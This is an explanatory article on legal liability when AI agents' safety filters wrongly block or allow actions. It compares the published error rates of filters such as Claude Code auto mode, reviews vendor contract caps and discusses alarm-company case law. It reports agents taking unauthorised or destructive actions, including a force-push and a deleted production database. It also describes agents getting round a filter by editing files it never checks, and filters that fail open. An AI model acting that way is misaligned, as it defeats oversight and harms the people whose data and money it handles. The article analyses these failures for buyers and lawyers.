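# Who is liable when an AI agent's safety filter wrongly blocks or wrongly allows an action

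## What is an inline safety filter, and how does it go wrong?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as paying invoices, editing and deleting files, sending email and running commands on other computers. Agents make mistakes, and attackers can trick them with instructions hidden in a web page or a document. Many companies therefore place an inline safety filter between the agent and the systems it acts on. This software checks a proposed action before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

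An inline safety filter can fail in two ways. A wrongful allow (a false negative) lets through an action the filter should have stopped, and a wrongful block (a false positive) stops an action that should have gone ahead. Either can cost a business a lot of money, and several companies may have played a part in the failure. The model provider makes the AI model the agent runs on. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The filter vendor, which is sometimes also the model provider, supplies the filter. Most of the law that divides the loss among them is older than AI agents, and how it applies depends a lot on what these filters do and how often they fail.

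### From tool call to enforcement

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its inputs, and other software then executes the call. The filter sits between the model and that software.

Microsoft documents this step for Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, using an email example. A user asks the agent to write to a customer, John Doe. The agent looks up the customer's address and proposes a call to the "Send email" tool, with that address in the "to" field and a hacker's address in the blind-copy field. Before the tool runs, Copilot Studio sends the proposed call to a separate checking service, along with the user's message, the recent chat, the results of earlier tools and the agent's reason for choosing this tool. The service answers block or do not block, and may add an explanation, such as that the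 blind-copy address is noncompliant. If the answer is block, Copilot Studio stops the agent and notifies the user.

The checking service decides whether to allow a tool call and Copilot Studio enforces the decision, and the two can belong to different companies. Only the platform that runs the agent can block a call, but a security company can sell detection of bad calls to customers on many platforms. Microsoft therefore lets customers connect Microsoft Defender, a system they have built themselves, or a service from another vendor, such as the security company CrowdStrike. According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, its filter receives the whole package of data but analyses only the tool's name and input values. Such a filter can recognise a suspicious address but cannot compare it with what the user asked for.

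Some failures occur where the two companies' systems connect. Copilot Studio gives the checking service one second to answer, and Microsoft states that the tool runs as planned if no answer comes. Engineers call this failing open, as opposed to failing closed, where the system refuses the action. Administrators can choose what happens on errors and late replies, and the default is "allow". CrowdStrike tells its customers that this setting also governs the one-second limit. If a harmful payment goes out because the reply took 1.2 seconds, the deployer has a wrongful allow, even though the vendor's analysis may have been correct, Microsoft's software behaved as documented, and the customer's administrator kept the default setting.

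A filter's configuration can produce a similar result without any delay. In detect-only mode, a filter raises an alert but does not stop the action, and CrowdStrike advises customers to start with monitoring and add blocking for the risks they find. According to its documentation, some of its rules transform data, for instance by hiding part of it, but Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole call. If a customer picks a transforming rule there, the customer gets a report and the call goes through unchanged.

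### Auto mode in Claude Code

Auto mode, a safety filter in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is unusually well documented in public. Anthropic supplies both the model and the filter, so its errors are easier to study without having to divide responsibility between companies. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Auto mode gives the job of approving actions to a second AI model, a classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the default starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

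Fixed rules allow many actions without sending them to the classifier. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project folder because programmers can review and undo those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding.

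Anthropic deliberately limits this material to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the output of tools, where an attacker could plant instructions. Anthropic accepts that the classifier will therefore lack some useful context. For example, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

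Anthropic measured wrongful blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. Stage one alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding stage two cut that to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. To measure wrongful allows, the company used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what its user had authorised. Stage one alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. The second stage therefore greatly reduced wrongful blocks but increased wrongful allows. Anthropic chose that balance, and another vendor could choose differently.

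The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also omits harm that nobody noticed, because every case comes from a session in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed change to shared code), and the classifier accepted this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history. The reason for the misses is more useful to a lawyer than the 17% figure, because courts have long experience with mistakes about the scope of someone's authority.

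After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic states that Claude Code refuses the action if the classifier returns no verdict, so it fails closed, whereas Copilot Studio fails open by default. Anthropic's engineers say a wrongful block usually means a single retry. That is plausible for programming, where there is nearly always another route, but an agent blocked from making a payment due by five o'clock may have no other way to pay on time.

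In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a controlled study that compared its filter, auto mode, with the people it replaces. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded what each of 1,053 paid professional testers did. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

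The gap is so wide that its direction is hard to doubt, even though the company selling the filter ran the study. Its size is less certain, because the testers worked in a practice environment with no code or customers of their own to lose, and may have approved commands more freely than an engineer with access to a live database would. Since every planted command was dangerous, the study could not measure wrongful blocks. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and an AI model did the grading. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and that warning is likely to come up in any later dispute.

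### One filter, many error rates

Much worse figures for the same product are also in circulation. They trace back to a stress test that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built from 128 tasks in software operations, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The tasks were ambiguous by design: the user's goal was clear, but the request left open which objects the agent might touch. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks again in November on newer software. The results for auto mode, beside Anthropic's own, look like this:

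| Test set | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 everyday tool calls by Anthropic staff | not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | not measured |
| 128 ambiguous tasks, April 2026: all actions | 81% | not given |
| The same, only actions that reached the classifier | 70% | 32% |
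| 128 ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |
| Recorded November actions, permitted scope added | 8% | 2% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to a different workload and see no contradiction. Part of the gap arises because 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. The classifier never receives edits made inside the project folder, so it cannot block them, and a customer might reasonably ask whether the vendor had made that limit clear.

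In their November work, Yang and colleagues found that filters often lacked the information they needed to judge an action. They tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose filters allowed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. One request, for example, was to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. When the researchers added the permitted scope to each request, the miss rates for the three products fell to between 8% and 26%, and wrongful blocks fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents ran the tasks again with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

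A stronger classifier model did not make up for the missing rule. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more than before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to one, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

An error rate therefore depends on the filter's workload and instructions as well as the filter itself. In a lawsuit, the vendor could cite 0.4% and the claimant 81%, and both figures would be real measurements. On this evidence, some of the responsibility for errors also lies with the deployer, who is usually best placed to write down what the agent may do. These scope statements may help less outside the laboratory, because the researchers took theirs from the answer key, and a busy company's instructions will have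 gaps.

Error rates also change over time. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A court would want the rate for the version running on the day of the loss.

Some filters wrongly block far fewer harmless prompts than others while stopping almost as many malicious ones. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters of three cloud platforms in early 2025. The filters screened prompts and answers, not actions, and the products have surely changed since, but the results are comparable because all three ran at their strictest settings over the same language model. One platform stopped 92% of malicious prompts on the way in and wrongly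 blocked 131 of 1,000 harmless ones. Another stopped 91% and wrongly blocked six. A customer of the first platform would have good reason to ask why it wrongly blocked so many more harmless prompts than its competitor.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Because harmful actions are rare in ordinary work, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even when it blocks few good actions. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and the filter has the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode. It would block 0.4% of the 9,980 good actions, or about 40. It would miss 17% of the 20 harmful ones, or three or four, and block the other 16 or 17. About 40 of its roughly 57 blocks, or 70%, would therefore be mistakes.

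In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *f* the rate of wrongful blocks among good actions and *m* the rate of misses among harmful ones, then

share of blocks that are mistakes = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*].

The result depends heavily on *p*. With the same filter, 96% of blocks are mistakes if two actions in 10,000 are harmful instead of 20, and 19% are mistakes if 200 are harmful.

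The example is an illustration, not a measurement of auto mode, because the two rates come from different data (everyday traffic and 52 hand-picked incidents) and the figure of 20 harmful actions is an assumption. The arithmetic matters in disputes because a filter can stop more than four-fifths of harmful actions and interrupt only one good action in 250, yet still be mistaken in seven of every ten blocks. A business that discovers that last figure may feel that it bought a broken product. Whether the trade-off was acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which varies enormously from one action to the next.

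### Three losses and the law that might cover them

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent for purchasing and office work, which makes the retailer the deployer. It gets the model from one company and pays another $60,000 a year for the safety filter. Three things go wrong.

In the *allowed payment*, a fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's. The agent proposes to pay it, the filter allows the payment, and the retailer loses $400,000. In the *allowed deletion*, the agent is clearing out old files, and the filter lets it erase a database that the retailer keeps for a business client. The client has a contract with the retailer but none with the filter vendor or the model provider, so it would sue either of those two as an outsider, meaning someone harmed by the agent who has no contract with the party sued. In the *blocked payment*, the agent tries to send a genuine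 deposit of $40,000 to secure a deal. The filter holds the payment and the deadline passes. The retailer still has the deposit but loses a contract that would have brought $400,000 in profit.

The agent's part in the deletion closely resembles a real incident. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software manages bookings for rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and the loss of customers' reservations. Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS were all connected with the command, but the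 rental businesses had chosen only PocketOS.

Three bodies of law could apply to losses like these. One is negligence, a part of tort law, which covers wrongs between people whether or not they have an agreement with each other. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. In the allowed deletion, the client might argue that a careful vendor would have caught such a destructive command. The blocked payment is harder to claim for because it injured nobody and damaged no property. Tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss under what American lawyers call the economic loss rule, and English law has a similar restriction.

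Strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. Legislators and judges developed it mainly to protect consumers from physical injury and property damage. Legal systems differ on whether software counts as a product and whether lost data counts as damage.

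If the filter vendor promised a certain performance and did not deliver it, the retailer can claim contract damages, which aim to put it in the position it would have been in had the vendor kept its promise. Those damages can in principle include lost profit, so a contract claim is the most natural one for the blocked payment. Usually only the parties to a contract can sue under it, and they can agree in advance to limit what either may recover. The retailer's chances against its vendor therefore depend first on what the vendor promised for its $60,000 a year and how much of the risk the vendor accepted.

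## What do the standard contracts say about a filter's mistakes?

Filter vendors' and model providers' standard terms apply unless a customer negotiates different ones. Under these terms, sellers promise at most that the software will work broadly as its documentation describes. They do not promise that it will correctly block or allow any particular action, and they normally limit what a customer can recover to a year's fees or less.

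### What filter vendors promise

HiddenLayer, an American security company, sells a product called AI Runtime Security, which inspects an agent's actions as it works and can raise an alert, remove sensitive data or block the action. HiddenLayer's *AI Discovery Product-Specific Terms* (2026) covers this product and several others. On wrongful allows, the company does not guarantee that the product will detect or prevent every attack, and describes it as a supplement to the customer's wider security programme. On wrongful blocks, it accepts no liability for disruption when the product responded automatically in line with the customer's own policies, or when another company's gateway or agent framework carried out the decision.

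Suppose the retailer's policy permits deposits of up to $50,000, but the filter holds one of $40,000. HiddenLayer could not rely on the exclusion for policy-based responses, because the block did not follow the policy. It could still rely on the exclusion for third-party enforcement, which applies whether or not its decision was right. So where one company decides and another enforces, as in Copilot Studio, the vendor would not be liable for disruption caused by its own mistaken decision. The platform would also have a good defence, since it only carried out the vendor's decision.

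The customer also takes responsibility for its settings. HiddenLayer disclaims liability for any action "taken or not taken" because of how the customer configured its policies, which covers both wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions. It also disclaims liability for failures caused by a badly configured connection to another system. If the retailer had set its platform to allow payments whenever the filter responded late, the vendor would call that the retailer's misconfiguration.

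HiddenLayer's *Master Terms* (2026), the main contract, contains the most useful promise for the retailer, which is that the products "will substantially conform to Documentation". Documentation means manuals and specifications, but not marketing materials. This promise covers malfunctions much better than misjudgements. If the manual states that the filter inspects every payment and a bug makes it skip the fraudulent one, the vendor has broken its promise, but if the filter inspected the payment and mistook the invoice for a genuine one, the vendor probably has not, because it expressly declines to warrant that its analysis will be accurate. A published error rate helps the retailer under this warranty only if it appears in the documentation, so a figure from a sales presentation would not count.

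Another clause treats anything that attackers send through the customer's systems as the customer's own content. HiddenLayer has no obligation to filter that content unless the product terms or the order form provide otherwise. The product terms describe filtering only as something the software "is designed to" do. A customer that wants a firmer commitment would need to get it into the order form.

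Other vendors promise less. Guardrails AI sells a platform for building and running checks on AI applications. Its *Terms of Use* (2025) provides the platform "as is", with no promise that it will match its documentation, and requires customers to judge whether the results suit their purposes. Gray Swan, a security company that also sells AI safety services, warrants in its *Terms of Service* (2024) that its services will meet their service levels. The only service level in the contract is a commitment to make reasonable efforts to keep the services available, which doesn't cover whether a filter's decisions are correct.

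### What model providers promise

The model provider's terms matter because its model proposed the bad action, and because some providers also supply the filter. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers to evaluate whether the model's outputs are appropriate for their use, including where a person should review them. A tool call is one of those outputs. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and warrants only that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules. A business that uses Claude Code with auto mode gets the model and the filter from one company, so it has one contract to sue under and one liability cap, whereas the retailer has two of each.

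OpenAI's business contract, the Services Agreement of May 2025, goes a little further by warranting that the company's services will match their documentation "in all material respects". The customer is still solely responsible for how it uses the outputs. If a model mistook a forged invoice for a real one, that probably would not breach the warranty, because the model could still match its documentation.

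OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which supplement its contracts with individuals and businesses, have the clearest language about agents. Under these terms, users decide what access and authority to give an agent, and they are responsible for what it does, including the transactions it makes for them. They must provide oversight that fits the possible consequences and promptly raise any transaction errors with their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates this clause to about September 30, 2026. Under the clause, the retailer in the allowed payment would have to take the error to its bank first, not to OpenAI.

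Individuals get weaker protection than businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems, and warn that these may not operate as the user intended. The terms exclude liability even for direct loss and, as a fallback, limit Anthropic's total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. A freelancer on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $120, however much work the agent deleted. Users must also cover Anthropic's losses from claims connected with their use of the service. These terms are from the American company; Anthropic publishes a separate version for people who contract with its Irish subsidiary. Consumer law in many countries restricts what such terms can do.

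### Caps, exceptions and indemnities

Companies' liability caps are similar, but the exceptions differ. The most common exception is gross negligence, which roughly means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake.

| Terms | Promise about performance | Liability cap | What lifts the cap for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, business | Substantially matches documentation | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
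| Guardrails AI, business | None | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, breach of confidence, misuse of intellectual property, indemnities |
| Gray Swan, business | Meets service levels | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Indemnities |
| Anthropic, business | None | 12 months' fees | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, business | Matches documentation in all material respects | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
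| Anthropic, consumer | None | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Nothing stated |

ConductAtlas records the same exceptions in OpenAI's business terms dated January 1, 2026.

All the business contracts also exclude consequential loss, and the exceptions to the liability cap don't always apply to this exclusion. Under HiddenLayer's contract, a customer that proved gross negligence could claim more than the cap of a year's fees, but still couldn't claim lost profits. Guardrails AI and OpenAI remove both limits for gross negligence, and Anthropic removes neither.

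A cap based on past payments is lowest for a new customer. Anthropic and OpenAI set the cap at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a business pays $5,000 a month and the agent destroys its records after two months, the cap is $10,000. HiddenLayer's cap applies to all claims combined, so two bad payments in one year share the same $60,000. A company on a free trial of the product can recover no more than $100 in total.

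Several of the contracts exempt indemnities from the cap, but all five companies indemnify their business customers only against claims that the product, or in some cases its output, infringes somebody's intellectual property. These indemnities don't cover a claim from a client whose database an agent deleted.

Customers give indemnities too, and some cover much more. Under Guardrails AI's terms, the customer must cover claims by others that arise from its use of the platform's outputs, which arguably include a verdict that an action is safe. Under OpenAI's business contract, the customer must cover claims related to the applications it builds on OpenAI's services. Neither indemnity is subject to the cap. If the client in the allowed deletion sued the model provider or the filter vendor directly, that company could try to recover its costs from the retailer.

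Two of OpenAI's clauses give customers a reason to keep its safety features on. Under the OpenAI service terms, a business loses its intellectual property indemnity for outputs if it disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filtering or safety features. Under the OpenAI business contract, a customer that bypasses the company's protective measures loses its protection against claims for consequential loss. Neither clause compensates a customer that keeps the filter on and is harmed by its mistakes.

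### Direct and consequential loss

The scope of the exclusions of consequential loss depends on a distinction that goes back to *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 that US courts also follow. The crankshaft of a steam engine broke at a flour mill in Gloucester. The owners gave it to carriers to take to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carriers delivered it several days late, the mill stood idle, and the owners sued for their lost profit.

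The court held that a party that breaks a contract must pay for loss that arises naturally from the breach, and for loss that both parties could reasonably have had in mind, when they made the contract, as a probable result of breaking it. The mill's lost profit met neither test. A late delivery would not usually stop a mill, because many millers would have had a spare shaft, and the court found that nobody had told the carriers that this mill could not run without the shaft.

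Lawyers often call loss of the first kind direct and loss of the second kind consequential, and English courts have traditionally read exclusion clauses that way. American courts more often treat the lost value of the promised performance as direct loss, and money the claimant lost in its other dealings because of the breach as consequential loss. Lost profit can be either. If a distributor's contract gives it the right to resell a product and the manufacturer refuses to supply it, the lost profit on those sales may well be direct.

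Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, warns that many of the losses a faulty agent is likely to cause typically count as indirect or consequential. Its examples include profit lost on a mispriced product and a database deleted by a coding agent. The warning is sound, but the classification is open to argument when the product is a filter. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), an American appeals court treated the lost value of a stolen mailing list as consequential, reasoning that the customer had bought email marketing, not the safekeeping of its list. A business that buys a filter is buying protection, so it could use the same reasoning to argue that its losses are direct.

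### What the retailer would recover

Suppose the retailer bought its filter on terms like HiddenLayer's. To recover the $400,000 it lost to a fraudster in the allowed payment, it must first show that the vendor broke a promise. If the filter examined the invoice and misjudged it, the claim probably fails here, because the vendor never guaranteed detection. The retailer has a stronger claim if it can prove a malfunction, for example that the filter should have compared the bank details with the supplier's record but did not.

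The parties would next dispute whether the loss was direct. The retailer would argue that losing money to a fraudster is the natural result when a filter meant to stop fraudulent payments fails to run. The vendor would reply that the retailer lost the money in a separate transaction with a criminal, and that the direct loss is only the difference in value between a working filter and a broken one. The retailer has the better argument under the English approach, but the outcome is less certain under the American approach.

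Even if the retailer wins on both points, HiddenLayer's cap limits its recovery to $60,000, or 15% of the loss, and the retailer bears the other $340,000. It would need to prove gross negligence to recover more. Gray Swan's terms would limit its recovery to $30,000, even if it proved gross negligence.

The retailer is unlikely to recover much more from the model provider. Anthropic makes no promise about performance, and OpenAI's promise concerns the documentation. If the retailer did establish a claim, a separate cap would apply, based on what it had paid for the model. With model fees of $36,000 over the past year, it could recover at most $96,000 from the two companies together, and only if it proved a breach by each.

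The retailer whose payment was blocked lost a $400,000 profit on the missed deal. Its position closely resembles the mill owner's, because in both cases a delay in sending something cost the claimant a profit that the other party knew nothing about. Under *Hadley*, the claim would probably fail even if the contract contained no exclusion, unless the vendor knew when it signed that the filter would screen urgent deposits for deals of this size. A warning on the day of the deadline would come too late, because the test is what the parties had in mind when they made the contract.

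The retailer almost certainly cannot recover the profit on its lost deal, because HiddenLayer's contract excludes lost profits by name. The retailer would gain little even if an English court read the clause narrowly. The clause excludes consequential loss "including" lost profits, and English judges have sometimes held that such wording covers only profits that are themselves consequential, but the lost deal is consequential under *Hadley* anyway. That leaves a small direct loss, such as staff time spent finding out why the payment had not gone through, and the vendor may not owe even that if another company's platform enforced the block.

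The cap therefore largely determines how much the retailer can recover for the allowed payment, but it hardly matters for the blocked payment, where almost no loss is recoverable. On these terms, a wrongful allow could cost the vendor up to $60,000 and a wrongful block close to nothing. A retailer worried about blocked payments would gain little from a higher cap. It would need the vendor to accept liability for specified lost profits.

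### When the deployer has promised more than its suppliers

The allowed deletion also involves a second contract, between the retailer and its client. Suppose the retailer promised to keep the database safe and to pay for any loss of data up to $1 million. If the deletion costs the client $700,000, the retailer owes the full amount. The client does not have to prove anything about the filter, because the retailer broke its promise to keep the data safe.

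It then tries to recover its loss from its filter vendor. At best, it recovers $60,000 and bears the remaining $640,000. It may well recover nothing, because HiddenLayer's terms expressly exclude loss of data and make customers responsible for their own backups. The vendor would also argue that money paid to settle a client's claim is consequential loss. PocketOS was in a similar position between its customers and its technology suppliers, although its terms with both are not public.

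Clifford Chance says that harm from agents often falls on third parties, who claim against the business that used the agent, and that this business usually has no clear way to recover the cost from its supplier. The retailer could close this gap by promising its client no more than its suppliers promised it. But a client that hands over its only copy of a database is unlikely to accept a $60,000 limit. The retailer may also have signed the client's contract years before it gave an agent access to the files.

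### The vendors' case for caps

Vendors have a serious argument for these limits. Guardrails AI's customers agree that the company set its prices in reliance on them, and Anthropic's business terms contain a similar statement. For example, a vendor with 100 customers, each paying $60,000 a year, has revenue of $6 million. Fifteen losses the size of the allowed payment, $400,000, would use up all of it. A single faulty update could also affect every customer at once. If it let through one such payment for each customer, the losses would come to $40 million.

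A vendor could accept the full risk and charge for it. If each customer had a one in 20 chance of a $400,000 loss each year, full cover would add at least $20,000 to each customer's annual price. Customers whose agents never pay out more than a few hundred dollars would pay for protection they don't need. The retailer knows the size of its largest invoices and the vendor usually doesn't, so the retailer may be able to protect itself more cheaply, for instance by having a person approve every payment above $10,000.

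Vendors also argue that the customer is in control, since it decides what the agent may do, which rules the filter applies and whether the filter blocks actions or only raises alerts. It would be strange if a customer could run the filter in detect-only mode and then hold the vendor liable for not blocking a payment.

That is a good reason to make customers answer for their own settings, but not to cap losses from a faulty update, which the customer can neither foresee nor prevent. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) proposes that whoever has both the right and the practical ability to make a decision should usually carry more of the risk. By that principle, the retailer should pay when its own rule was too loose, and the vendor should pay when its software failed to apply a good rule. A flat cap of a year's fees applies in both cases,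 unless the vendor was grossly negligent. The argument about price is a better defence of the cap in these cases, and a customer can test it by asking what a higher cap would cost.

### What customers are negotiating

Large customers can ask for better terms. According to Clifford Chance, a company buying a valuable or custom-built system may be able to obtain warranties written for AI, wider indemnities, better cover for the losses that matter most to it and a higher liability cap. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have this option. The firm expects suppliers to offer better terms as agents become more common, as suppliers of online software did, and says customers often face a trade-off between a lower price and a fairer division of liability.

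Mayer Brown writes about integrators, the firms that design and install agents inside other companies, so its advice only partly applies to a filter bought by subscription. In integrator deals, the parties often agree to "super caps", which are higher liability limits for particular kinds of claim. The integrator's fees may still be small compared with the harm a fast-moving agent can do, and Mayer Brown observes that neither side can estimate the risk well. As a result, the argument over liability may shape the whole deal. An integrator that must promise results before studying the customer's systems will charge extra for the risk.

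Super caps would help with only some filter errors. A separate $1 million limit for fraudulent payments could cover the entire allowed payment if the retailer could also prove a breach. But if the contract still excluded lost profits, the blocked payment would remain uncompensated.

A more promising approach is to have the vendor promise in the contract that the filter will meet set error rates. Because one successful test proves little about a system that may behave differently each time, Mayer Brown suggests acceptance tests that measure performance statistically on an agreed set of cases, with thresholds for accuracy and speed. The retailer and its vendor could, for example, agree that the filter will hold no more than 1% of 2,000 genuine past payments and miss no more than 10% of 200 planted frauds. Published figures vary enormously with the workload, but here both parties would have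 chosen the workload in advance. The retailer would also have something definite to prove. The parties would need to repeat the test after launch, because the result can go out of date when the vendor changes its model or fraudsters change their methods.

The firm also recommends a contractual right to the agent's logs and decision records. Without them, the retailer might never learn whether the filter misjudged the invoice, answered too late or did not receive it. The retailer's claim against the vendor depends on which of these happened.

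It is hard to tell how often companies obtain such terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) examined more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the start of 2023, and found that few contained terms written for AI. This suggests that specially negotiated AI terms were not yet routine by May 2026, even among companies whose agreements are important enough to file. It does not show that companies buying agents ignore the risk, because the search probably included many agreements in which AI played little part. Contracts that don't have to be filed may also look different.

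Court decisions may not add much more, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. A retailer that bought on the published terms has little room to negotiate after a loss. Its best hope of recovering more is to persuade a judge or arbitrator not to apply the limits in those terms.

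## When do courts refuse to enforce limits on liability?

Courts in the US and England usually enforce a liability cap that two businesses have agreed to, even when it leaves one of them bearing most of a large loss. Judges assume that companies can read a contract, compare prices and buy insurance, and that a customer knows better than its supplier how much it stands to lose. Most of the exceptions depend on how badly the supplier behaved. Many courts will not let a company limit its liability for gross negligence, wilful misconduct (roughly, harm it caused on purpose or knew would follow), or fraud, such as lying about a product's test results to win a sale. English judges can also strike out a cap because the term itself is unreasonable, regardless of how the supplier behaved.

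The closest older cases involve burglar and fire alarms. An alarm company, like a filter vendor, sells detection for a fee far smaller than the loss it guards against, and its contracts often limit its liability to a few hundred dollars.

### Alarm companies and the $250 cap

The owner of a 42-storey skyscraper in Manhattan paid Holmes Protection to monitor its fire alarm and pass any signal to the fire department. On a Saturday in April 1985, the building's staff asked Holmes to suspend the service during some work, and Holmes restored it that night. On Monday the chief engineer, unaware that the service was back on, called to have it restored. The dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, mistakenly thought the caller wanted it off. He ignored the fire signals that began arriving seven to nine minutes later. The owner claimed more than $7 million for the fire damage, but Holmes's contract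 limited its liability to $250 or 10% of the annual charge, whichever was less.

In *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (1992), New York's highest court held that these clauses could not protect Holmes if it had been grossly negligent. The trial judge had called the episode a mere "misadventure", but the higher court found enough evidence of gross negligence to require a trial. Holmes's dispatcher was wrong about what the customer had authorised, as auto mode was in most of the misses that Anthropic examined.

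Gross negligence is hard to prove in New York. The conduct must "smack of intentional wrongdoing" or show reckless indifference to the rights of others. On the day it decided *Sommer*, the New York Court of Appeals ruled against a fur dealer whose alarm did not sound during a burglary. The dealer's expert said the alarm company should have installed more sensors and inspected the system after the dealer moved in. The court considered this ordinary negligence at most and enforced the liability cap. In 1993 an art gallery lost a similar case, *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services*, although a lower court had described a "major vulnerability" at a likely entry point and a system far below industry standards. In another case, an employee twice failed to respond to a burglary signal despite hourly reminders, and the New York Appellate Division, an intermediate court, still enforced the cap.

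A bank did better in 2012 because it alleged that its alarm companies had known about the fault. Burglars spent several hours cutting into the vault of Abacus Federal Savings Bank and took about $590,000 in cash and $927,000 of property from customers' safe deposit boxes. Nobody called the police until staff arrived on Monday. ADT had supplied the main alarm and Diebold the backup, each under a contract that capped its liability at $250. The bank's expert said the phone line had failed 17 times in the previous three months. The bank alleged that both companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning, and that neither had investigated or warned the branch. In *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc* (2012), Judge Ciparick held that these allegations, if true, amounted to gross negligence.

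Diebold nevertheless avoided liability because its contract required the bank to insure against theft, look only to the insurer for any loss, and give up its claims against Diebold. The court treated this as an agreement about who would buy insurance, enforceable even in a case of gross negligence. ADT's contract let the bank decide whether to buy insurance, so the claim against ADT could continue, but only for the bank's own losses, not those of its box holders. A filter vendor could copy Diebold's clause if insurers will sell its customers cover for an AI agent's mistakes.

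In New York, gross negligence defeats only clauses that exclude liability entirely or reduce it to a nominal sum. The state's highest court held this in 2020 in *Matter of Part 60 Put-Back Litigation*, a dispute over mortgage securities. This limit matters more for software than for alarms, because a cap of $250 is plainly nominal, but a filter vendor could argue that $60,000 is not. A customer is therefore much safer if the contract itself lifts the cap for gross negligence, as only some of the standard terms do.

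A California statute bars contract terms that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the statute also bars terms that only limit damages for wilful injury. The ruling does not apply to a claim solely for breach of contract, even if the supplier broke the contract deliberately.

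### Delta v. CrowdStrike

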